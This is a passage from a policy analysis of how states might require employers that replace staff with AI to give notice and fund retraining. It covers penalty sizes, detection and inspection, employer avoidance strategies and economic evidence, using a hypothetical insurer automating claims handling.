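Suppose the insurer's AI system is already settling all the claims. Giving workers ninety days' notice would cost the insurer nearly $1.8 million in wages for people with no work to do, and back pay would cost the same. If back pay were the only penalty, the insurer would save money on average by giving no notice, unless it was certain to get caught.

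The fine might change this, but the bill doesn't specify whether failing to warn 120 people is one violation or 120. If it is one, the fine adds $10,000 and the chance of getting caught must still exceed 99%. If it is 120, the fine adds $1.2 million and a 60% chance is enough. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the House version allowed a fine of up to $10,000 per employee, which would have settled the question.

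The penalties work better against an employer that can still plan ahead. If the insurer gives notice while the handlers still have claims to settle, it loses only about $660,000 from their reduced effort. Back pay alone then deters it if the chance of getting caught exceeds 37%. This table shows the fine per worker, on top of back pay, at which the insurer would break even.

| Chance of getting caught | Notice would start before the system takes over | Notice would start once the system has taken over |
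|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12,600 | $59,200 |
| 50% | none | $14,800 |
| 80% | none | $3,700 |

A 20% chance may be too high if workers have to sue. About one in five employers that skipped notice in GAO's 11 states would have faced a suit if employers there had skipped it as often every year as they did in 1990 and all 66 lawsuits had been against them. The true share must have been lower, unless GAO missed many cases, because some suits came from other states and others concerned layoffs.

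A legislature is unlikely to approve a fine of $59,200 per worker. Even the maximum federal fine for illegally employing a child in dangerous work is $16,035, according to *A Slap on the Wrist*, a partisan report in which House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats argue for tougher penalties. Raising the chance of detection is more realistic.

Another option is to remove the cap on back pay, so that wages keep adding up until the employer gives notice. If the insurer went uncaught for a year, it would owe $7.2 million for that year plus $1.8 million for the notice period. A 20% chance of paying $9 million is just enough to deter it, even when the handlers have no work left. The insurer could also limit what it owes by giving notice late. Deducting what the handlers earned elsewhere would be fairer but would weaken the deterrent. Courts would need some discretion over honest mistakes.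 An earlier version of SB 951 let them reduce penalties for an employer that had investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying.

California's existing penalty is much weaker. Besides back pay, an employer can owe $500 for each day of the violation. For 60 days that is $30,000, or $250 per handler. The employer avoids this penalty by paying the workers within three weeks of ordering the layoff, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The waiver gets money to workers quickly, but it lets an employer that wants to keep a layoff secret pay workers instead of giving them notice.

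Minnesota's bill also had weaker penalties for refusing to fund retraining than for failing to give notice. It attached back pay and fines only to the duty to give notice. An insurer that gave full notice and then refused to pay for any training would have been named on a public list and lost access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, though losing that access wouldn't matter to an employer that receives no state aid. The bill preserved other legal remedies, so a court might have ordered the insurer to pay if someone had brought a case.

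If 30 handlers each wanted a $10,000 course, refusing would save the insurer $300,000. A drafter could require the insurer to pay each handler twice the value of any support it withheld. Refusing would then cost more on average than paying for the courses if the chance of getting caught was above 50%.

### Checking what an employer did

A state can't rely on employers to report themselves, as New York found when it added a question about AI to its layoff notices. Inspectors would do better to start with records that employers and workers file for other reasons, and ask for company documents only when something looks wrong.

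1. **Find layoffs without a notice.** The federal programme behind GAO's audits flagged any workplace where at least 50 people claimed unemployment benefits within five weeks, and state officials then phoned the employer. A labour department could compare such a list with the notices it has received, using tax numbers instead of company names. The law would have to permit this use of the data. Dismissing ten people a month would not trigger the flag, so the department should also compare each employer's payroll reports over 12 months. The insurer's would show a drop from 400 staff to 280.
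2. **Find out why people left.** Payroll reports don't distinguish a dismissal from a resignation, and many large layoffs are seasonal. The department can ask the employer for a list of leavers with dates and reasons, then contact some of them. They know when they first heard about the layoff, what they received and whether they signed a release. Some will have complained already.
3. **Compare the dates with the software.** This step matters only if the law charges more for automation. Contracts and invoices show when the insurer bought the system, and its logs show when it began settling claims. If the insurer built the system itself, there may be no purchase to find, so inspectors would need the logs and internal staffing plans.
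4. **Read what executives told investors.** The earlier version of SB 951 let anyone report a violation if they supplied evidence such as a securities filing or a shareholder report. An insurer that blames falling demand in its notice but credits AI in its annual report has some explaining to do. Companies also exaggerate what AI has done for them, so such a statement justifies an inspection but doesn't prove a violation. A privately owned insurer may publish nothing.
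5. **Confirm the support.** Bank records show whether the insurer paid severance and wage top-ups. For training, the college should confirm enrolment, fees and completion, because the employer has a reason to overstate them. An employer shouldn't owe a penalty because one handler dropped out. But if 30 enrol and two finish, inspectors should look at the course.

More detailed payroll reports would make the second step easier. Another California bill, SB 1054, would have employers report each worker's occupation and hours, so inspectors could immediately see a sudden fall in the number of claims clerks. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1054* (2026) puts the likely cost at no less than the low tens of millions of dollars. That cost is hard to justify for enforcement alone, since inspectors could get similar details by questioning only the employers flagged in the first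 step.

The department should also inspect a few employers at random. Otherwise it would see only the violations its filters are designed to find and never learn how many it misses. Random inspections would give the legislature an estimate of the chance that a violator is caught, which it needs to set the fine.

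## Predicting how employers will respond

An insurer can legally reduce what it owes by changing its plans, and inspectors can only catch insurers that break the law. The hypothetical insurer might decide against the AI system, hire fewer people in the years before it buys one, or arrange for another company to employ the handlers. Its choice depends on how the cost of the obligation compares with the savings.

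### Whether the insurer would still automate

Automation pays if the present value of the savings exceeds the price of the system plus the cost of the obligation:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{S}{(1+r)^t} > K + D$$

$S$ is the yearly saving after running costs, $T$ is the number of years the system lasts, and $r$ is the interest rate. $K$ is the price of the system and $D$ is the cost of the obligation.

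Suppose the insurer's $5 million system costs $1.2 million a year to run and lasts five years. It saves $7.2 million a year in wages, or $6 million after running costs. At 8% interest, five years of these net savings are worth $24 million today. The system and the $3 million support package together cost $8 million, so the insurer goes ahead. It would still go ahead if the package cost $18 million.

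The package matters more where AI saves little. It costs $25,000 per dismissed handler, or about $6,300 a year when spread over five years, so it prevents automation only where the system would otherwise save less than that per post each year, after all its other costs. If the insurer gives notice while it still needs the handlers, and only 30 of them take the training, the package costs about $8,000 per handler and the threshold falls to $2,000 a year. Society loses little when an employer drops such a project, because the software would have been only slightly cheaper than the worker.

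If the system soon needed replacing, the package could also stop the insurer from automating, but only if the insurer doubted that it could get a good replacement, perhaps because it feared that the supplier would triple the price. One year of savings is worth $5.6 million, which covers the price of the system but not the system and the package together. However, the insurer would not have to pay for the package again when it replaced the system, because it would already have dismissed its handlers.

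The insurer can also install the system without dismissing everyone it replaces. It would owe $25,000 for each dismissal, which equals five months' pay. If it expects to need a handler again within five months because someone else is about to retire, keeping the current one is cheaper.

### The effect on hiring

An employer that expects to automate will consider the obligation when it hires. The expected cost of a new handler rises by

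$$h = \frac{p\,d}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the insurer will dismiss the handler after $t$ years, and $d$ is what it would then owe. With an even chance of dismissal after three years and a $25,000 duty, the extra cost is about $9,900. Over three years, that adds roughly $3,850 a year to the cost of a $60,000 job, or 6%. A charge of $5,000 per dismissal, with a shared fund paying for the remaining support, would add only about $770 a year.

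France tried something similar in 1987 with the Delalande tax, which employers owed when they dismissed older workers. In 1992 it removed the tax for workers hired after the age of 50. Behaghel, Crépon and Sédillot (2008), in *The perverse effects of partial employment protection reform*, found that the rate at which unemployed people over 50 moved into work then rose by between a third and a half, relative to younger people. This suggests that the tax had been discouraging employers from hiring them. The tax's effect on layoffs was less clear, and was sizeable only after 1998, when its rates were highest.

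French employers could avoid the tax by hiring a 45-year-old instead of a 52-year-old. A transition obligation covers workers of all ages, so the insurer can't avoid it by hiring younger people, but it can use software or a contractor instead of hiring anyone. One remedy, suggested by the French exemption, is to start support after a year's service and increase it with further service, so that a new hire adds little to what the employer might owe. Recent hires also tend to lose less when dismissed.

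Lower wages could cancel the effect on hiring. *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (Lazear, 1990) showed how this works for severance. A new handler who expects severance worth $9,900 could accept $9,900 less in wages, in effect buying insurance against job loss from the employer. The insurer's total cost would then be the same as without the law, so it would have no reason to hire fewer people.

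An employer can't pass the cost of support on to workers through lower pay if a minimum wage or fixed pay scale prevents it. Some workers also can't afford to give up pay now for money they may receive years later, and banks won't lend against it. A worker has no reason to accept lower pay in return for a layoff tax that goes to the state, or for a course they don't want. The insurer has already agreed pay with its 400 current handlers, so it would bear most of the cost for them at first. If pay for new staff later falls to reflect the cost, they will pay for much of their own protection.

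In Lazear's European data, severance requirements seemed to reduce employment, which suggests that wages don't adjust fully. But countries with generous severance differ from others in many ways. Addison and Teixeira, in *What Have We Learned about the Employment Effects of Severance Pay?*, used a longer period and added other labour-market rules to the comparison. They found some support for a link between severance pay and unemployment, but little sign of the other harms Lazear reported.

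Hiring can fall even if employers never think about future dismissals. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as humans. A firm replaces a worker with AI if

$$12\,(w - c) > F$$

where $w$ is the wage, $c$ is the cost of the AI system per period, and $F$ is the cost of a dismissal. With AI at 70% of the human wage and a low dismissal cost, 12.2 fewer people had jobs. When Fofanah raised the dismissal cost enough to stop all replacements, the loss was still 5.0 jobs, because AI won openings that people would have filled.

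The loss was larger, at 27.7 jobs, when AI cost as much as a person and firms dismissed nobody. Cheap AI had led firms to expand, which created openings for people too. These numbers come from invented settings and fixed wages, so they don't predict what would happen in a real market. But they show that a rule about dismissal can work as intended and still leave much of the harm unaddressed.

### Attrition and staggered layoffs

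The insurer could avoid dismissals by leaving posts empty as people quit. With 10% of staff leaving each year, this would take about three years, during which the insurer would have an average of 60 more handlers than the system requires. Whether it paid them to do little or delayed the system to keep them busy, it would give up nearly $11 million in savings to avoid a $3 million package.

Attrition makes more sense where turnover is high. If 36% of handlers left each year, attrition would take only ten months and the insurer would give up about $3 million, the same as the package would cost. Attrition is also cheap when a system takes over gradually, because there are fewer surplus staff to pay. A drafter can therefore expect attrition mostly in jobs that people leave often, such as call-centre work.

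California's notice law misses most such job losses. *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* (Burns, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in May 2026 to recommend changes to the law within 180 days.

Staggering layoffs is a cheaper way to avoid paying for the package if the law counts dismissals over only 30 days. With a threshold of 50, the insurer could dismiss 49 handlers at once, another 49 a month later and the last 22 a month after that. The delay would cost $465,000 in wages, but the insurer would owe no package. If the law counted dismissals over 12 months, the same plan would take two years and cost about $5.6 million, which is more than the package would cost.

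Even with a longer window, the cost still jumps at the threshold. The 50th dismissal would make the insurer owe support to all 50 people, or $1.25 million at $25,000 each. An employer planning 52 dismissals would have a strong reason to keep three of those workers. The law could instead require a small share of the support from the tenth dismissal and raise it to the full amount by the 50th.

### Staying small, or claiming to be small

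Many duties in French law, including the duty to set up a works council, have applied to firms once they reach 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, noticed that far more French firms reported 49 employees than 50. They reasoned that firms stay small when the profit from growing is less than the cost of the duties. In their model, better managers run larger firms, so a threshold keeps some capable managers from employing more people.

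They estimated from the shape of this spike and the shortage of larger firms that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, and small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without bearing the cost of the rules.

Much of the spike at 49 employees may not be real, because it comes from what firms wrote on their tax returns. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues counted workers in payroll records instead, in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), the spike disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold and about 70% of those just above it reported fewer workers than they had. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one worker, and firms with 51 to leave out two, so careless counting is an unlikely explanation.

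Reporting a false employee count seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported count passed 49. Firms faced no penalty for a mistake on the tax return, while errors in payroll records could lead to heavy fines. Unions looking for firms without a works council could usually see only the reported count.

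If Askenazy and colleagues are right, the 3.4% estimate is much too high, because it assumes that firms obeyed the rules or stayed small to avoid them. The same problem affects a finding about innovation, because studies of the 50-employee threshold generally used the sizes that firms reported. The US think tank ITIF (2021) summarises that research, which covered more than 150,000 French firms and found that those just below 50 employees innovated less when their markets grew.

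Counting staff from payroll records makes it harder for employers to understate their headcount to avoid a transition obligation, and harder to hide dismissals. It doesn't help when a firm really does stay small, but increasing the duty gradually with headcount, instead of imposing it in full at 50 employees, would weaken the reason to do so.

### Contractors, relocation and other explanations

If the insurer hires an outside company to settle its claims, that company can use AI without dismissing any of its own staff. A law that covers all layoffs, whatever the cause, still applies to the insurer when it dismisses the 120 handlers. But the law doesn't cover work that an employer has given to contractors from the start, because the employer can end their contracts without a layoff.

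US employers have responded to dismissal rules by hiring through agencies before. *Outsourcing at Will* (Autor, 2003) attributes as much as a fifth of the growth in temporary-help agencies between 1973 and 1995 to state court rulings that made it riskier to dismiss employees. An earlier version of California's SB 951 would have counted contractors who had worked for the employer in at least six of the previous 12 months, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A similar rule would remove much of the advantage of hiring the claims staff through an agency.

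The insurer could also escape a state law by moving its claims department across the state border and installing the system there. But avoiding the $3 million package would save it only $7,500 for each of the 400 jobs it moved, and replacing experienced staff would probably cost more. Cal-WARN already requires notice when an employer moves most of a site's operations at least 100 miles, or moves a call centre abroad, however few people are affected. The same events could trigger a transition obligation.

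Employers can easily give a false reason for layoffs. They have readily cited AI in public announcements but not in New York's official notices. If they had to support laid-off workers whatever the cause, they would gain nothing by giving a different reason.

### Dismissal costs and new technology

A rule that makes dismissal expensive could slow automation by making it harder to replace people, or speed it up by making people less attractive to employ. Between 1970 and 1999, courts in many US states made it easier for dismissed workers to sue. *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) uses the timing of these rulings to study their effects.

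After the rulings, manufacturers used more capital per worker, which fits the idea that they were replacing labour with machines. Their total factor productivity, a measure of output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell. Employers hired and shed fewer people, and fewer new firms started. But employment grew strongly, which the theory doesn't predict. Autor and colleagues called their findings tentative.

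Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, found more innovation after the same kind of ruling. They argue that employees have less reason to work on a promising idea if the company can dismiss them once it succeeds and keep the reward. A rule against dismissing people in bad faith makes this harder. One version of the paper reports increases of 12.2% in patents and 18.8% in citations to them. The effect of the bad-faith rule appeared only in industries that innovate a lot.

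These results conflict less than they seem to, because patents record new ideas, while productivity measures what existing factories get from their workers and machines. A factory owner may buy machines mainly to avoid hiring and get poor value from them, while a research laboratory in the same state produces more inventions.

The results for new firms conflict, since Acharya and colleagues found that the laws encouraged their creation. Only about a dozen states adopted the bad-faith rule, so unusual growth in a few of them could produce either result, and a drafter shouldn't rely on either finding.

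Acharya and colleagues also compared countries in *Labor Laws and Innovation*, and report that stricter dismissal laws led to more innovation and faster growth, especially in industries that depend on new ideas. They ran US tests based on the WARN Act, which is much closer to a transition obligation than a right to sue is. But the Act had little visible effect at first on how many workers received notice, so it is hard to see how it could have changed innovation much.

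The argument about dismissing inventors may apply to a claims department as well as a research laboratory. The insurer needs its handlers to check the AI system's decisions during the trial and correct its mistakes. A handler who expects to leave with nothing has little reason to help. Guaranteed support might improve cooperation, but none of these studies tested that.

Evidence on robots suggests that employers may respond to the condition by automating more. Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, found that countries whose labour institutions favour workers more also invest more in industrial robots. However, other differences between countries, such as an ageing workforce, could also explain this pattern. German works councils, by contrast, made little difference to whether a workplace installed robots.

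There is less evidence on AI. German companies have adopted it quickly despite the rules on social plans. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites French research which found that AI adoption can increase a firm's employment on average. Strict dismissal rules evidently haven't kept AI out of either country, but companies might have adopted it faster under looser rules.

A transition obligation probably slows the replacement of existing staff slightly and encourages employers to use AI for new work. The hypothetical insurer will still automate its existing claims because the savings are so large. If it starts selling pet insurance, it may use AI from the first day to avoid hiring handlers it might later have to support.

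### Competitors that never hired the workers

A new insurer could handle the same number of claims with the AI system and 280 staff, and it would owe nothing for the 120 people it never hired. Over five years, the package would cost the existing insurer about $750,000 a year that its rival wouldn't have to pay. Germany increases this kind of advantage by exempting companies in their first four years from imposed social plans.

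Competition from the rival makes the obligation less likely to stop the existing insurer from automating. If the insurer kept all 400 handlers, its costs would be $6 million a year higher than the rival's, eight times the yearly cost of the package. An insurer that is already losing money may fail before it recovers what it spends on the system and the package, which is another reason for a shared fund to support workers at failing companies.

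Funding support with a payroll levy favours new firms further. At 0.3% of payroll, the existing insurer pays $72,000 a year before it automates. A rival that needs only 20 staff, at the same average pay, contributes $3,600 even if it sells as many policies. A levy on premium income would charge both companies the same amount for the same business. It would also make the rival contribute when its lower prices cause layoffs elsewhere. But it would take a larger share of profits from an insurer with thin margins.

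The existing insurer could copy its rival by setting up a new subsidiary, sending all new claims there and letting the old department shrink. The law should therefore treat companies under common ownership as one employer when counting staff and dismissals.

### Whether delay is a benefit

Slower automation may help workers even if the same jobs eventually disappear. Levy Yeyati models an economy in which displaced workers have to pass through a retraining system with limited places. The number who complete the move to new work each year is

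$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho U/Z}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of people retraining or waiting, $Z$ is the most the system can handle in a year, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people finish when there is no queue. With few people waiting, twice as many entrants means nearly twice as many completions. Once the queue is long, extra people mostly wait, and some give up and leave the labour force.

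Levy Yeyati compares two paths to the same final level of automation. AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of that level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% on the fast path. Workers who find new jobs on the fast path also enter them over a shorter period, which temporarily lowers wages in those jobs.

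An employer that displaces a worker doesn't pay for the delay this causes other people in the queue. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs everyone else in the system the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later the cost is 0.46 years, partly because the model discounts later losses. An employer can therefore profit from automating early even when society would be better off if it waited.

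The fast path is still better for society overall if AI raises productivity enough. In the model, the remaining gain at full adoption has to be at least 7.2%, or 12% if time outside work has no value. A drafter who expects a larger gain should prefer faster automation and spend some of the proceeds on the people it displaces. The calculation gives displaced workers' losses no extra weight and treats retraining capacity as fixed, although governments can add retraining places over time.

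A flat transition obligation would cause very little of this delay. By waiting a year, the hypothetical insurer would lose $6 million in savings and gain only about $640,000 in interest from postponing the $8 million cost of the system and package. The notice period may delay the layoffs by 90 days if the insurer doesn't plan ahead, but Levy Yeyati's two paths differ by ten years.

A drafter who wanted more delay could set a higher charge for dismissals when training places are full. This would match the harm to others more closely than a flat charge. But training places also fill up in recessions, when some employers can least afford to pay, so the higher charge should apply only to employers that are still profitable.

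### Clauses that limit each response

| Employer's response | What the evidence suggests | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Drops projects with small savings | likely in theory, with little effect on large savings | keep the charge per dismissal modest |
| Hires fewer people in exposed jobs | clear effect in France, mixed results across countries | start support after a year and increase it with service |
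| Uses AI for new work instead of hiring | more capital per worker in US factories, and more robots where institutions favour workers | pay for part of the support from a shared fund |
| Cuts posts through attrition | happens in a simulation, and is cheap only where turnover is high or the system arrives gradually | require yearly reports of abolished posts and a payment to the fund for each |
| Staggers layoffs | lawyers say that employers do this | count dismissals over 12 months |
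| Stays below a size threshold | a large spike in reported sizes, none in payroll records | count staff from payroll records and phase in the duty |
| Uses contractors | growth in US temporary-help agencies | count contractors after six months |
| Moves the work elsewhere | little direct evidence | treat a move as a layoff |
| Gives another reason for the cuts | common when the reason could affect what the employer must do | apply the duty whatever the cause |
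| Innovates less | US studies point to more patents but lower productivity | no special clause |
| Loses business to new firms | studies disagree on whether dismissal rules discourage new firms | base the levy on income and give young firms no exemption |
| Automates later | a benefit in one model, but a flat duty causes little delay | charge profitable employers more when training places are full |
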